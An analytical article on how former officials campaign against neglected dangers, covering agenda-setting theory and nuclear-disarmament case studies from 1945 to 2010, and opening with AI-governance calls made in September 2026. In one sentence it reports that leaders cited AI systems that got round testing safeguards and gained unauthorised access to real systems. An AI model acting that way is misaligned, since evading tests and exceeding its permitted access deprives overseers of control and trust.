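# Retired statespeople as advocates on emerging technological risks

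## What a former official can do for a neglected risk

Former presidents, ministers and heads of international bodies sometimes spend part of their retirement pressing governments to deal with dangers those governments have neglected. Such campaigns began with nuclear weapons after 1945 and have since extended to climate change, pandemics and artificial intelligence. Their effect is hard to establish, because a government that acts after a famous person's warning usually had other reasons to act.

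Two documents from 21 September 2026 show how hard it is to tell whether former leaders influence serving ones. The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded in 2007, published a set of principles on AI and accused the world's governments of failing to protect their peoples from it. On the same day, 22 people still in office signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Office of the President of Finland published. They included the prime ministers of Canada and Australia, the German chancellor and three foreign ministers. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had started the call, according to the office's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Both groups wanted common international standards for AI. To judge whether the former leaders influenced the serving ones or something else prompted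 both groups, we need to understand how governments come to notice a problem and be careful about what counts as influence.

A retired statesperson, or former official, is someone who once held high political, diplomatic or international office. The term excludes retired military officers, though they make a useful comparison. An issue entrepreneur is someone who spends time, reputation or money to get a problem onto governments' agendas. Some former officials do this alone, while others join a group. An elder group is a standing body of former leaders that takes public positions. An eminent-persons commission is a temporary panel, led by well-known former officials, that studies a problem and publishes recommendations.

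### How a problem reaches governments

The agenda is the short list of problems that officials are giving serious attention to at a given time. The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of how a problem gets onto it in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He described three processes, which he called streams, that run at the same time and mostly independently. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as something government ought to fix. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often long before anyone asks for them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of minister, lobbying and the public mood.

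Little happens while the streams are separate. Occasionally a crisis or an election opens a policy window, a brief period when a proposal that officials previously ignored can pass. Someone then has to join the streams by persuading people in power that this proposal addresses this problem and that now is the time to act. Kingdon called that person a policy entrepreneur. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis say his model applies under ambiguity, when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. For instance, people can blame a reactor accident on bad management, on bad design, or on a technology nobody should use, and each interpretation leads to a different remedy.

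A solution has to be ready before a policy window opens, because attention often moves to another problem before officials can work out options, and most windows close before anyone uses them (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016). A disaster does not always open a window. The political scientist Thomas Birkland found in 1998 that a disaster's effect on the agenda depends on factors such as how clear its causes are and whether organised groups are ready to use it, according to Signé's literature review, *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (2026). Signé also discusses Åsa Knaggård's idea of a "problem broker", who works only on getting people to see a problem and leaves the solutions to others. Former officials have both acted as problem brokers and promoted solutions, and the term "issue entrepreneur" covers both roles.

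Cairney (2017) argues in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that most scholars apply Kingdon's scheme superficially, without connecting its concepts to their evidence. Almost any reform looks in hindsight like three streams meeting, so the scheme is poor proof that a particular person made the difference. It is still good for asking what was missing at a given moment.

Kingdon also wrote about a single government, whereas guarding against a danger such as nuclear war requires many governments to accept the same restraint. The standard account of how that happens is Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). It defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as the rule that armies should spare medics. Successful norms pass through a life cycle. First, "norm entrepreneurs" working from some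 organisation persuade a group of states. Once enough states have joined, the norm reaches a tipping point and cascades, and later states follow because they want to conform, to look legitimate, or to satisfy their leaders' self-esteem. Eventually people stop arguing about the norm.

Finnemore and Sikkink trace the rule about medics to one man, the Genevan banker Henry Dunant, who witnessed the battle of Solferino in 1859 and then helped found what became the Red Cross. From other campaigns, they conclude that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before a third of states have adopted it, though they admit that nobody has a good theory of why it tips when it does. The campaign for women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to win over twenty states, roughly a third of those at the time, and won some forty-eight more in the next twenty years. The ban on anti-personnel land mines had 60 supporting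 states by May 1997, also about a third, and by their count 124 states had taken up the treaty by the end of that year. It also matters which states join. Some are "critical" because the goal fails without them, as France and Britain were for the ban because they made land mines. Others are critical because of their moral stature, as South Africa was under Mandela.

By this measure, the September 2026 call is at an early stage. Its signatories came from 20 countries, compared with the roughly 64 that make up a third of the United Nations' membership. The Elders ask the United States and China to open negotiations, but neither country signed.

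### Why governments neglect unfamiliar dangers

Officials tend to notice a problem when an indicator changes suddenly, when there is evidence that an existing policy is failing, or when a focusing event, such as a disaster or scandal, draws attention to it. A technological catastrophe that has never happened produces none of these signals. For example, no statistical office publishes a yearly count of engineered pandemics, and there is no existing programme that could draw complaints.

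Ministers have even less reason to act on a danger that is unlikely in any given year. Suppose the annual chance is one in a hundred. A minister who serves four years has about a 96 per cent chance of leaving before the danger strikes, whether or not they act. A country that leaves it alone for fifty years has about a 40 per cent chance of suffering it. A minister who tries to prevent it must spend money and political effort now, and will probably have nothing to show for it at the next election.

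The people who understand a new technology best are often the people who sell it. Signé reports an argument by Khanal and colleagues (2025) that the largest technology companies have become "super policy entrepreneurs", able to promote some AI issues and hold others back. Schiff (2024), whom Signé also cites, found that public attention on social media drew American legislators' attention to AI when the subject was economics but not when it was ethics. The Elders also name rivalry as a cause of neglect, because commercial and geopolitical competition drives out the cooperation that safety needs. A government that holds back while its rivals do not may fall behind them.

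A champion outside government can make up for part of this. A well-known person who speaks out gives journalists and officials a reason to discuss a danger in a year when nothing has gone wrong, and can keep doing so for longer than most ministers stay in office. A champion adds less once incidents have begun to draw attention to a danger, and AI is no longer quite a danger without incidents. The leaders who signed the September 2026 call pointed to AI systems that had already got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

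A former official's fame is not evidence that a danger is real. Governments sometimes ignore a warning because competent people investigated it and found it weak, and a famous advocate can then draw attention away from a more serious risk. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that people promoting a norm never see it as a bad one. Deciding whether a risk is neglected or just small therefore requires other evidence.

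### What leaving office gives and takes away

Former officials have some advantages that few other advocates have. Those who will not seek office again can recommend measures that would lose a serving politician votes. Some former leaders do return, however, and a rash campaign might hurt their chances. *Life after political death* (Theakston, 2012), a survey of research on former leaders, cites Jean Blondel's study of 860 postwar leaders, of whom 19 per cent led a government again and another 8 per cent came back as ministers.

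A well-known former official can get an article published and a phone call returned. Their name can also serve as an elite cue, a signal from a prominent person that the public or officials use as a shortcut in forming an opinion. The cue may be stronger when the person speaks against type, taking a position opposite to what their record, party or interests would lead an audience to expect, and experimenters have tested this. Former officials differ greatly in influence, though. In his book *Diplomatic Afterlives*, the political scientist Andrew Cooper argues that former leaders of the second rank have to band together to have much effect, as Minas (2015) reports in *Book Review*. This is a large part of why elder groups exist.

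Access to successors is perhaps a former official's most important asset, and it is the hardest to see from outside. The Global Leadership Foundation, which describes its work in *Helping Leaders Govern*, sends small teams of former presidents, prime ministers and ministers to advise serving heads of government in confidence. Such access depends on the relationship between the two leaders, which Theakston finds varies with party, factions within the party, and how one came to replace the other. Theakston also finds that many former leaders "may in many cases not actually count for much" with their successors.

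Former officials have more time than earlier generations did, since politicians now tend to reach the top younger and live longer. Some also have a motive that comes from their time in office. Cooper sees ex-leaders "making up for what they did or didn't do while in office", and according to Minas he reads Bill Clinton's work on HIV/AIDS this way. Irina Belenky's catalogue of American ex-presidents, which Theakston reviews, has a category for people like this, "embracers of a cause". Its other categories cover those who long for a comeback, dabble in party politics, retire quietly, seek vindication or perform dignified public service.

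Despite these gains, former officials lose nearly everything that made them powerful. They can't sign an order or instruct a civil servant. Shortly after leaving the White House, Harry Truman said that two hours earlier, five words from him would have reached every capital in the world. "Now, I could talk for two hours and nobody would give a damn." Clinton put it more kindly, saying "you lose your power but not your influence". American ex-presidents keep staff, an office allowance and a travel budget, but most other former high officials have to raise money for such things or do without.

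Former officials also suffer two losses that get less notice. Their secret information goes out of date, and does so quickly when the technology is changing fast. A defence minister who left office ten years ago knows how governments handled the last generation of systems but may know very little about this one. They also have nothing to trade, whereas a serving minister can offer another government a vote, a loan or a base in return for its agreement. Finnemore and Sikkink say campaigning networks can rarely coerce powerful states and so have to persuade them, and the same is true of a retired prime minister. The former Australian foreign minister Gareth Evans coined the phrase "relevance deprivation syndrome" for the withdrawal symptoms of losing office, which are one reason to look carefully at why a former leader has taken up a cause.

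### Levels of influence and tests of attribution

Campaigners, and sometimes historians, use "influence" to mean anything from a newspaper headline to a dismantled missile. These effects fall into three levels. Level 1 is attention, meaning the danger comes up in speeches, hearings, news coverage and officials' conversations. Level 2 is a commitment by a serving government in law, treaty, budget or declared policy. Level 3 is a change in the danger itself, such as fewer warheads or a laboratory where accidents are less likely.

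Policy research gives good reason to expect some efforts to fail or weaken at each step. Signé's review describes long lines of research on why many issues reach the agenda without leading to policy, and why adopted policies achieve less than intended. A government can also recognise a norm without changing its behaviour. Finnemore and Sikkink note that the United States felt obliged to explain why it went on using land mines in South Korea, which is a sign that it recognised the emerging norm against them. The September 2026 call sits at the upper edge of level 1 on this scale. Serving leaders signed it, but they asked companies to develop safety protocols and UN members to "explore creating" an institution, without attaching a deadline or money.

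Attribution means showing that an intervention caused a result, not just that it came before the result. Three tests apply to every case.

The timing test is whether the intervention came before the government began to act. It can rule out a claim of influence but can't establish one. Principles published on 21 September 2026 cannot have persuaded people whose own statement appeared that day, though earlier private conversations might have. The Norwegian news agency NTB had reported on 16 September, in an article Digi.no carried as *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), that Støre was already in close contact with foreign colleagues about AI. He told the agency that if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, the government would have stepped in. A researcher at the AI company Anthropic had issued a public warning the week before.

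The next requirement is a documented channel to decision-makers, such as a record of a meeting, a memoir in which an adviser credits the former official, or a draft speech containing the borrowed passage. Most studies of where norms come from follow a proposal from person to person in this way, a method political scientists call process tracing. A channel shows that the argument reached decision-makers, but they may already have agreed with it, or may have used a famous visitor as cover for something they had already decided to do.

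The hardest test is to give a plausible account of what would have happened otherwise, and comparisons can help. According to the research on suffrage that Finnemore and Sikkink draw on, no country gave women the vote before 1930 without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but after 1930 countries did so with no such pressure. There is therefore a strong case that a suffrage movement was necessary in the 1920s, and a much weaker one for the 1940s. For former officials, the equivalent comparison is whether governments without a champion did the same thing at about the same time. Kingdon's model also suggests caution, because if a crisis opened a policy window, several people may have been waiting with similar proposals, and the famous one will tend to get the credit.

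Even with careful use of these tests, the record is biased because failed interventions leave few traces. If fifty former ministers each took up a danger and forty-five failed, histories and memoirs would mostly cover the other five. Finnemore and Sikkink note that many emerging norms never reach a tipping point. Cooper's book focuses on Carter, Clinton, Gorbachev, Blair and Mandela, and he concedes that this reinforces an impression of exceptionality. The well-known cases therefore overstate how often such efforts succeed, and no one can calculate a success rate because no one has counted the attempts.

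Some successes also go unrecorded. A former president's confidential advice may work without ever becoming public, and a prevented disaster leaves no event to observe. Cooper grants that The Elders have had no "defining moment" in which people saw them make the difference in a crisis, and Minas replies that the same is true of most diplomacy between states. The reply is reasonable, but one could defend a group that achieved nothing in the same way. Hidden successes are probably far fewer than forgotten failures, if only because people who have influenced a government seldom keep it secret forever.

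## Former officials against nuclear weapons, 1945–1999

Failed campaigns against nuclear weapons are easier to trace than failed campaigns usually are, because the campaigners were famous and put their proposals in writing. When George Shultz, William Perry, Henry Kissinger and Sam Nunn called for a world free of nuclear weapons in January 2007, people at least as eminent had been making similar appeals for sixty years. In *Disarmament Redux*, the journalist J. Peter Scoblic (2008) compares the disarmament movement to waves that wash in and recede, "sometimes changing the beach, but ultimately leaving the shoreline intact".

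Jonathan Pearl argues in the Strategic Studies Institute's *Forecasting Zero* (2011) that little in the later push was new. In his reading, American governments had offered much the same for 65 years, with arms control and nonproliferation measures now and disarmament at some unspecified later date. If he is right, former officials who called for abolition were asking for something governments already said they wanted, so governments could easily agree with them and do nothing.

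### Stimson's memorandum

Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, had overseen the building of the atomic bomb. On 11 September 1945, ten days before he retired, he gave Harry Truman advice on the Soviet Union in the *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945). He expected the Soviets to have a bomb within four to twenty years whatever Washington did, and it took them four. He cared more about whether they would be willing partners by then. He thought that if the United States kept negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", they would grow more suspicious and work faster on a bomb.

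Stimson wanted the United States, after consulting Britain, to make the Soviet Union a direct offer. The United States would stop improving and making bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It would also lock away its existing bombs if all three agreed that none would use one in war without the consent of the others. He insisted on a direct approach because he thought the Soviets would not take seriously a plan that a large group of small countries had debated. He had changed his mind since July, when he advised Truman to go slowly on sharing anything with Russia until it gave its citizens more liberty.

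The cabinet discussed the bomb on 21 September, and Truman asked those present for their views in writing. Robert Patterson, who was about to succeed Stimson, replied that he was "in thorough agreement" with him (*Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*). In November, Truman instead joined the British and Canadian prime ministers in calling for the elimination of atomic weapons through the United Nations. American officials then drew up a plan for an international authority to control the dangerous parts of nuclear technology. The version that Bernard Baruch presented to the UN in 1946 required the United States to give up its bombs only after the controls were working, and the Soviets rejected it.

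Truman's government thus reached level 2, a public commitment, but through the kind of international debate that Stimson had expected to fail. Stimson probably did not cause the commitment, since atomic scientists and other officials also wanted international control. No one can know whether Stalin would have accepted a direct offer, though he was already working on a bomb. No later figure in this history had better access than Stimson. He could hand his paper to the president, the cabinet discussed the subject, and his successor backed him, but he still did not get the direct approach to Stalin that he wanted.

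### The case against first use, 1982

Since NATO's founding in 1949, the United States had promised to use nuclear weapons first if necessary to stop a conventional Soviet invasion of Western Europe. In April 1982 four Americans who had helped run that policy asked the alliance to study giving it up. McGeorge Bundy had been national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, and Robert McNamara had been their secretary of defense. George Kennan had been ambassador to Moscow, and Gerard Smith had led the first strategic arms talks. The Reagan Library's *Nuclear Freeze/Nuclear Policy (3)* (2021), a folder of White House papers, contains their *Foreign Affairs* article and a draft reply.

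They argued that nobody had ever given a persuasive reason to believe that even the smallest use of nuclear weapons would stay limited, so the only clear barrier against general nuclear war was the line between using none and using any. The threat to use nuclear weapons first dated from a time of overwhelming American advantage, and it was losing credibility now that carrying it out could ruin the United States. It was also dividing the allies, who were quarrelling over 572 new American missiles due in Europe.

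"Nuclear Weapons and the Atlantic Alliance" (1982) proposed keeping a promise to respond to any nuclear attack on West Germany. It accepted that NATO would need stronger conventional forces and admitted that nobody knew how much stronger. It also considered a halfway policy of "no early first use", which would allow a few nuclear strikes to avert final defeat, but rejected it because exceptions easily become rules.

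Bundy and McNamara sent Reagan an advance copy on 3 April through William Clark, his national security adviser, and offered their help. Someone at the White House drafted a twelve-page rebuttal, which argued that if any use of nuclear weapons might end in general war, as they had warned, Moscow had an excellent reason not to attack. The drafter added that fear of nuclear strikes forced Soviet commanders to disperse the troops they would need to mass for an invasion, that matching Soviet forces would be expensive and would almost certainly mean conscription in the United States, and that the allies had never asked Washington to drop its promise.

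Both sides accepted that a small chance of catastrophe can deter an attacker. They disagreed about whether NATO should keep taking that risk when it might be able to buy enough conventional forces instead. Neither side could settle the question because nobody knew how much those forces would cost.

Four West Germans, the foreign policy scholar Karl Kaiser, the former defence minister Georg Leber, the Christian Democratic politician Alois Mertes and the retired general Franz-Josef Schulze, replied in the next issue of *Foreign Affairs*. They mainly objected that NATO existed to prevent all war, and that without the threat of first use the Soviet Union could calculate the risks of a conventional attack. Two of them made a similar point to America's Catholic bishops in a letter that Crisis Magazine published as *A Letter from Germany to U.S. Bishops*. Geography explains much of the disagreement.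 According to the Heritage Foundation's *America's Stake in the NATO Nuclear Debate*, the gravest danger for Americans was escalation to a war between the superpowers, while for Germans the threat of escalation might be the last chance of avoiding a devastating war confined to Europe.

Leber's signature also shows a weakness in relying on former officials, since the other side has them too. A White House planning paper from the same folder, on countering the anti-nuclear movement, recommended special attention to "retired government officials of special prominence" as possible allies.

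NATO kept its strategy in June 1982, when allied leaders meeting in Bonn promised to use their weapons only in response to attack, which left them free to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union pledged that same month not to use nuclear weapons first, but Western governments put little trust in the pledge. The historian Theodore Draper also doubted such declarations. He argued in The New York Review of Books that nobody could enforce one, and that no-first-use advocates' own call for more conventional troops proved that the nuclear threat had been militarily useful. A reader of the magazine replied that a pledge would at least force NATO to abandon its plan to use short-range nuclear weapons against a conventional attack it could not otherwise stop. The reader had a point, because armies train and buy equipment to suit their doctrine.

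The article reached only level 1. On 22 April, Clark set out how the White House should respond to anti-nuclear feeling. He mentioned the evangelist Billy Graham, forty Catholic bishops and the mayor of Pella, Iowa, but none of the four authors. He thought the government's case needed a spokesman with "the abilities and stature of a Henry Kissinger". Kissinger signed the abolition appeal 25 years later. Pearl credits public and congressional pressure with pushing Reagan into talks on cutting strategic weapons. Former officials made the movement look more respectable, but it was already large.

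By 1991 NATO had adopted a doctrine of "last resort", as Bundy and two co-authors note in *Reducing Nuclear Danger* (1993). This was close to the halfway policy the four had rejected. NATO adopted it nine years after their article, when the Warsaw Pact had collapsed and no plausible invasion remained for nuclear weapons to stop.

### Common security

The Palme Commission probably had more effect, though in Moscow rather than Washington. Olof Palme, a former Swedish prime minister, led the commission while his party was in opposition, and it published its report, *Common Security*, in 1982. Its members included the former American secretary of state Cyrus Vance and the former British foreign secretary David Owen. They argued that in the nuclear age no country could make itself safe by making its adversary less safe, so enemies would have to seek security together. Their proposals included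 removing battlefield nuclear weapons from a zone along the line that divided Europe.

NATO did not create the zone, but one of the commissioners, Georgi Arbatov, ran the main Soviet institute for the study of the United States and later advised Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1986 Gorbachev told a Communist Party congress that security between the two superpowers could only be mutual. The political scientists Thomas Risse-Kappen and Matthew Evangelista have traced how such ideas reached the Soviet leadership from Western social democrats and arms control specialists, through people like Arbatov. The timing is consistent with this account, as the report appeared three years before Gorbachev took power.

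This is the strongest case before 2007 because it passes the timing test and has a documented channel. The change in declared Soviet policy counts as level 2. The 1987 Soviet–American treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles, counts as level 3, but it is uncertain how much the commission contributed to it. Scientists had been carrying similar ideas between the blocs for decades, and a failing economy gave Gorbachev his own reasons to end the arms race.

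Ford (2025), in *Struggling with The Bomb*, objects to all such claims. He argues that the waning of the Cold War made arms reductions possible and that campaigners get undeserved credit for them. This is a good argument against crediting street protest with the treaties, but it is weaker against crediting the idea of common security. If that idea influenced Gorbachev at all, it helped bring about the improvement in security conditions that Ford describes.

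The Palme Commission is an awkward example of advocacy by retired officials, because Palme became prime minister again a few months after its report appeared and Arbatov had never left the Soviet establishment. A well-placed Soviet member may have mattered more than several famous Western ones.

### Abolitionists after the Cold War

The largest cuts in nuclear arsenals came at the end of the Cold War. According to Pearl, Washington and Moscow withdrew as many as 17,000 short-range weapons in 1991 and 1992 through matching announcements, without waiting for a treaty. In Kingdon's terms, this was an open policy window, and most of the former officials who wanted abolition spoke up after it had closed.

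In 1995 a panel at the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, called for abolition on national security grounds. Its members included General Andrew Goodpaster, once NATO's supreme commander, and Paul Nitze, who had advised presidents from Truman to Reagan on nuclear weapons. Pearl writes that the panel's recommendations "largely fell on deaf ears".

The Australian government of Paul Keating set up the Canberra Commission in 1995. Its members included McNamara, the former French prime minister Michel Rocard and Lee Butler, a retired American general. Their report of August 1996 asked the nuclear powers to commit to abolition and to begin at once by taking their forces off alert, separating warheads from missiles and agreeing not to use nuclear weapons first. Keating had lost an election by then, and his successor, John Howard, passed the report to the United Nations but did little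 to promote it. The nuclear powers did not adopt its programme. The report reached level 1, mainly among diplomats and specialists.

Butler had commanded all American strategic nuclear forces until 1994. In December 1996 he called for the elimination of nuclear weapons in a speech at the National Press Club in Washington, and 58 generals and admirals, 16 of them American, signed a statement in favour of abolition. The Clinton administration was not persuaded. A 1997 presidential directive kept a wide range of nuclear options, and the defence secretary, William Cohen, suggested in an interview that people who expected a swift move to abolition did not belong in the administration. This case was also level 1.

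Retired officers are included here only for comparison, but Butler's case is useful because he had already changed a good deal of nuclear policy while in uniform. In *General Lee Butler Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, he recalls that he cancelled $40 billion of new weapons programmes and that the number of targets in the American war plan fell from 12,500 to 3,000 during his command. He also recommended taking bombers off nuclear alert, and the president agreed. These were level 3 changes. The Soviet collapse made them much easier to defend, and Butler acknowledges that he took command just as the Cold War was ending. Still, he achieved far less after he retired, even though his convictions were stronger.

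Nitze, who had pressed for a stronger nuclear arsenal for most of his career, made a last appeal in October 1999, when he was 92. He wrote in *The New York Times* that he saw no compelling reason not to "unilaterally get rid of our nuclear weapons". He thought conventional weapons could do whatever the United States needed. That same month the Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests, a far smaller step. Scoblic counts the op-ed among the appeals that went largely unheard, and it barely reached level 1.

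Pearl's explanations for the stall suggest that a better messenger would not have helped much. Washington had turned to the Gulf War, German reunification and the expansion of NATO. The mass movement of the 1980s had lost its urgency as the arms race eased. Fear of a Soviet attack had given way to fear of terrorists and "rogue" states getting the bomb, which drew attention to other countries' weapons. Government officials resisted changes to the nuclear forces and disagreed about what those forces were now for. With no crisis and few voters demanding action, a president had little to gain by taking on that resistance.

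### Conversion after leaving office

McNamara, Butler and Nitze all helped to run the nuclear arsenal before they condemned it, and critics have asked why they waited. In an article republished by Common Dreams (2007), the columnist James Carroll reports that the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton adapted the phrase "retirement syndrome" to describe people who criticise a policy they created once they are no longer responsible for it. Carroll welcomes such conversions but thinks they would be worth much more if they came while the person could still act. *Obama's Abolition of Nuclear Abolition*, published by Common Dreams, is harsher, complaining that people who convert after leaving office avoid the work of turning their rhetoric into policy.

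The White House drafter had already made a version of this charge in 1982. The drafter pointed out that the administration in which McNamara and Bundy served had pressed the first-use commitment on the allies most forcefully, and wondered whether guilt over Vietnam had affected their judgement. That passage is in square brackets, perhaps for deletion, and the drafter conceded that the proposal had to be judged on its substance.

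The usual explanation for officials' silence in office is that dissent is punished. This helps to explain why junior staff keep quiet, but it explains less about ministers. A contractor with a mortgage is much more exposed than a secretary of defense, who can resign and find other work. The Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons lab employee fired after publishing scathing critique* (2014) documents the case of James Doyle, an analyst at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. In 2013 he published an article arguing for the abolition of nuclear weapons, which was President Obama's stated goal. The laboratory had cleared the article as unclassified, but declared it classified after publication. It suspended his clearance, docked his pay and dismissed him the following year. Doyle said that managers had told him he was part of a round of layoffs, and an internal review found no infringement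 of intellectual freedom.

Secrecy is a better excuse in Butler's case. Nobody had let him see the whole nuclear war plan until he took command in January 1991, after almost thirty years in the Air Force. Within three months of reading it, he thought it grotesque.

McNamara wrote in 1983 that he had privately advised Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first. By that account he was not a late convert, but his advice raises a more serious problem, because the allies were relying on a promise that the American secretary of defense did not want to keep. Others dissented in writing while still in office. Stimson argued for an approach to Moscow in 1945, and Kennan argued inside the State Department in January 1950 against relying on first use. Both failed to change policy, so it is far from clear that the later converts would have succeeded by speaking up sooner.

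## The 2007 nuclear-abolition op-eds and their path to the White House, 2006–2010

Paul Nitze and Lee Butler failed to move American policy towards nuclear abolition in the 1990s, and by 2006 the idea had few defenders in Washington. In 2009 President Barack Obama made it a declared aim of the United States. In between, George Shultz, Henry Kissinger, William Perry and Sam Nunn published two articles in *The Wall Street Journal* supporting abolition. Shultz and Kissinger were Republicans and former secretaries of state, Shultz under Ronald Reagan and Kissinger under Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford. Perry, who had been Bill Clinton's secretary of defense, and Nunn, a former chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, were Democrats. Obama publicly credited the four with helping to inspire his policy, so this looks like the clearest success any such campaign has had, although it is harder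 to say how much of the change they caused.

### From Reykjavik to *The Wall Street Journal*

In October 1986 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik and came close to agreeing to eliminate all nuclear weapons. The deal collapsed because Reagan would not accept limits on his planned missile defence system. Shultz, who was there, later became a fellow of the Hoover Institution, a conservative research centre at Stanford University, where he often discussed arms control with the Stanford physicist Sidney Drell. These talks gave them the idea of a conference on the summit's twentieth anniversary, as they recall in their *Preface* to its papers. The conference took place on 11 and 12 October 2006, and they published the papers as *Implications of the Reykjavik Summit on Its Twentieth Anniversary* (2007).

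The push for abolition came from Max Kampelman, a conservative Democrat who had been Reagan's chief negotiator at the Geneva arms talks. He had called for abolition in *The New York Times* in April 2006 and was developing the idea with Steven Andreasen, a former member of Clinton's National Security Council staff. At the conference, Kampelman said in *Zero Nuclear Weapons* that neither party had shown it could govern in a period of international crisis, so he was turning to scientists and experts. He argued that the world should pursue Reagan's vision because terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons remained serious threats. The journalist David Hoffman, who was in the audience, writes in the Arms Control Association's *Band of Brothers Against the Bomb* that the talk struck him as "woefully idealistic".

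Shultz had kept his distance from Kampelman's idea until then, but after the talk he announced that he favoured abolishing all nuclear weapons. He had not said so in public since Reykjavik, according to Philip Taubman, a former *New York Times* reporter whose book *The Partnership* (2012) is the fullest history of the group.

Shultz, Perry and Nunn then worked towards a joint article and later recruited Kissinger. Taubman told the Ploughshares Fund, in *Behind the Scenes*, that the process was "halting, often circuitous" and that the men agreed on all points only very late. Nunn had slowly come to support abolition. According to Fay's (2012) critical review of *The Partnership* in the *Cato Journal*, he thought that international work to secure nuclear material was losing momentum and needed "something big" to regain public attention.

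Kissinger was the most reluctant of the four. He told Taubman that he signed out of respect for the others and "might not have gone all that distance had I done it by myself". A friend of his told Taubman that Kissinger did not really believe in the project and would have liked a way out. The Los Angeles Times' *'The Partnership' review* calls this a hedge, since Kissinger could share the credit if nuclear weapons were abolished and claim foresight if they were not. The four agreed more on reducing nuclear dangers than on eliminating the weapons.

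Taubman's account needs some care, because the foundation that helped pay for the campaign also helped pay for his book, as Carnegie Corporation of New York (2015) acknowledges, and because reviewers disagree about his sources. Hoffman writes that Taubman interviewed all of his subjects, while *The Partnership*, a review from the British-American security institute BASIC, finds access to Kissinger notably absent. Taubman quotes Kissinger directly, so they spoke at least once, and a friendly chronicler would be unlikely to invent Kissinger's doubts.

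### The goal and the steps

In *A World Free of Nuclear Weapons*, published on 4 January 2007, Shultz, Perry and colleagues (2007) granted that nuclear weapons had been essential to security during the Cold War but argued that relying on them was now "increasingly hazardous and decreasingly effective". North Korea had just tested a bomb and Iran was enriching uranium. They warned that new nuclear states would lack the safeguards against accidents and unauthorised launches that Washington and Moscow had built up over decades, and that terrorists, who have no territory or population to threaten in return, might get a bomb.

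The long-term goal was a world without nuclear weapons, which the four wanted the nuclear powers to turn into "a joint enterprise". They gave no date for reaching it and did not explain how governments would verify or enforce it. The near-term programme was more definite and had eight steps:

- changing how the nuclear powers deploy their weapons, so that leaders have more warning and an accidental launch is less likely
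- continuing to make large cuts in all nuclear forces
- eliminating short-range weapons designed for deployment close to an enemy
- working with the Senate to ratify the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which it had rejected in 1999
- securing all weapons and weapons-usable material to the highest standard
- bringing uranium enrichment under control, with a guaranteed supply of reactor fuel at a reasonable price
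- ending the production of material for bombs and removing bomb-grade uranium from civilian use
- trying harder to resolve the regional conflicts that lead states to want nuclear weapons.

The four claimed that other countries would see the steps as neither fair nor urgent without the goal of abolition, and that nobody would believe in the goal without the steps. They reasoned from the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to get them and the nuclear powers promised to give theirs up over time. Many of the steps depend on the non-nuclear states, which have to guard their own uranium, accept inspections and leave parts of the fuel industry to others. They have less reason to agree if the nuclear powers mean to keep their bombs for ever. Every president since Nixon had reaffirmed the treaty, but so little action followed that non-nuclear states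 had grown sceptical.

The claim that the steps need the goal is weaker than the claim that the goal needs the steps, because it is a prediction about how other governments will behave. Washington and Moscow can lengthen their own warning times without anyone else's agreement. The programme that Nunn and the Republican senator Richard Lugar created in the early 1990s began without a US commitment to abolition and secured a great deal of Soviet nuclear material. Fay objects that India, Israel and Pakistan built their bombs for local reasons, so disarmament by the former superpowers might not influence them. The four partly anticipated this objection by including regional conflicts in their list of steps.

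Pairing the goal of abolition with practical steps had a political advantage, whether or not the logic holds. Someone who doubted that abolition was possible could still support the article for its steps, which seems to be roughly what Kissinger did. The pairing also combined two positions within Nunn's organisation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington charity that he and the media owner Ted Turner had started in 2001. Turner wanted to aim for abolition at once, while Nunn preferred practical measures. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Nuclear Threat Initiative* (2011) quotes the charity's former president, Charles Curtis: "Ted was the vision guy. Sam was the next-steps guy."

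Existing disarmament campaigns had supplied most of the article's proposals. Two weeks after it appeared, the Global Security Institute's *GSI eNewsletter* (2007) told supporters that the four had endorsed everything the institute and similar organisations had sought for years. Two members of the institute's own programme, the former diplomats Thomas Graham and James Goodby, had taken part in the Hoover conference. A note below the article lists Graham, Goodby, Drell and Kampelman among the 17 participants who endorsed its view, but only the four best-known men signed it.

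### The campaign behind the articles

The article drew comment for longer than the few days an op-ed usually gets because the four already had an organisation, money and time to follow it up. They launched the Nuclear Security Project, which NTI coordinated with the Hoover Institution. The project commissioned research on problems the article had left open, such as how inspectors could verify that a country had no bombs. It also arranged for the four to meet senior officials abroad, and produced a documentary about them, *Nuclear Tipping Point*, in 2010.

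Foundations provided most of the money. Turner had pledged $250 million in shares of the internet company AOL to NTI, but the share price collapsed and NTI nearly shut down. Carnegie Corporation gave it nearly $4 million between 2004 and 2011. The Hewlett Foundation also supported Shultz's project at Hoover, and its 2009 grant of $150,000 covered 47 per cent of the project's annual budget of about $320,000.

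The article also helped to attract money for other groups. The Hewlett Foundation began a nuclear programme in 2008 that eventually made 128 grants worth $24.7 million, with much of the money going to the Carnegie Endowment, the Ploughshares Fund and Stanford. ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015), an evaluation of the programme, lists the op-ed as one of three reasons the foundation thought quick policy gains were possible, along with Obama's election and the interest of countries such as Brazil and Turkey in nuclear power.

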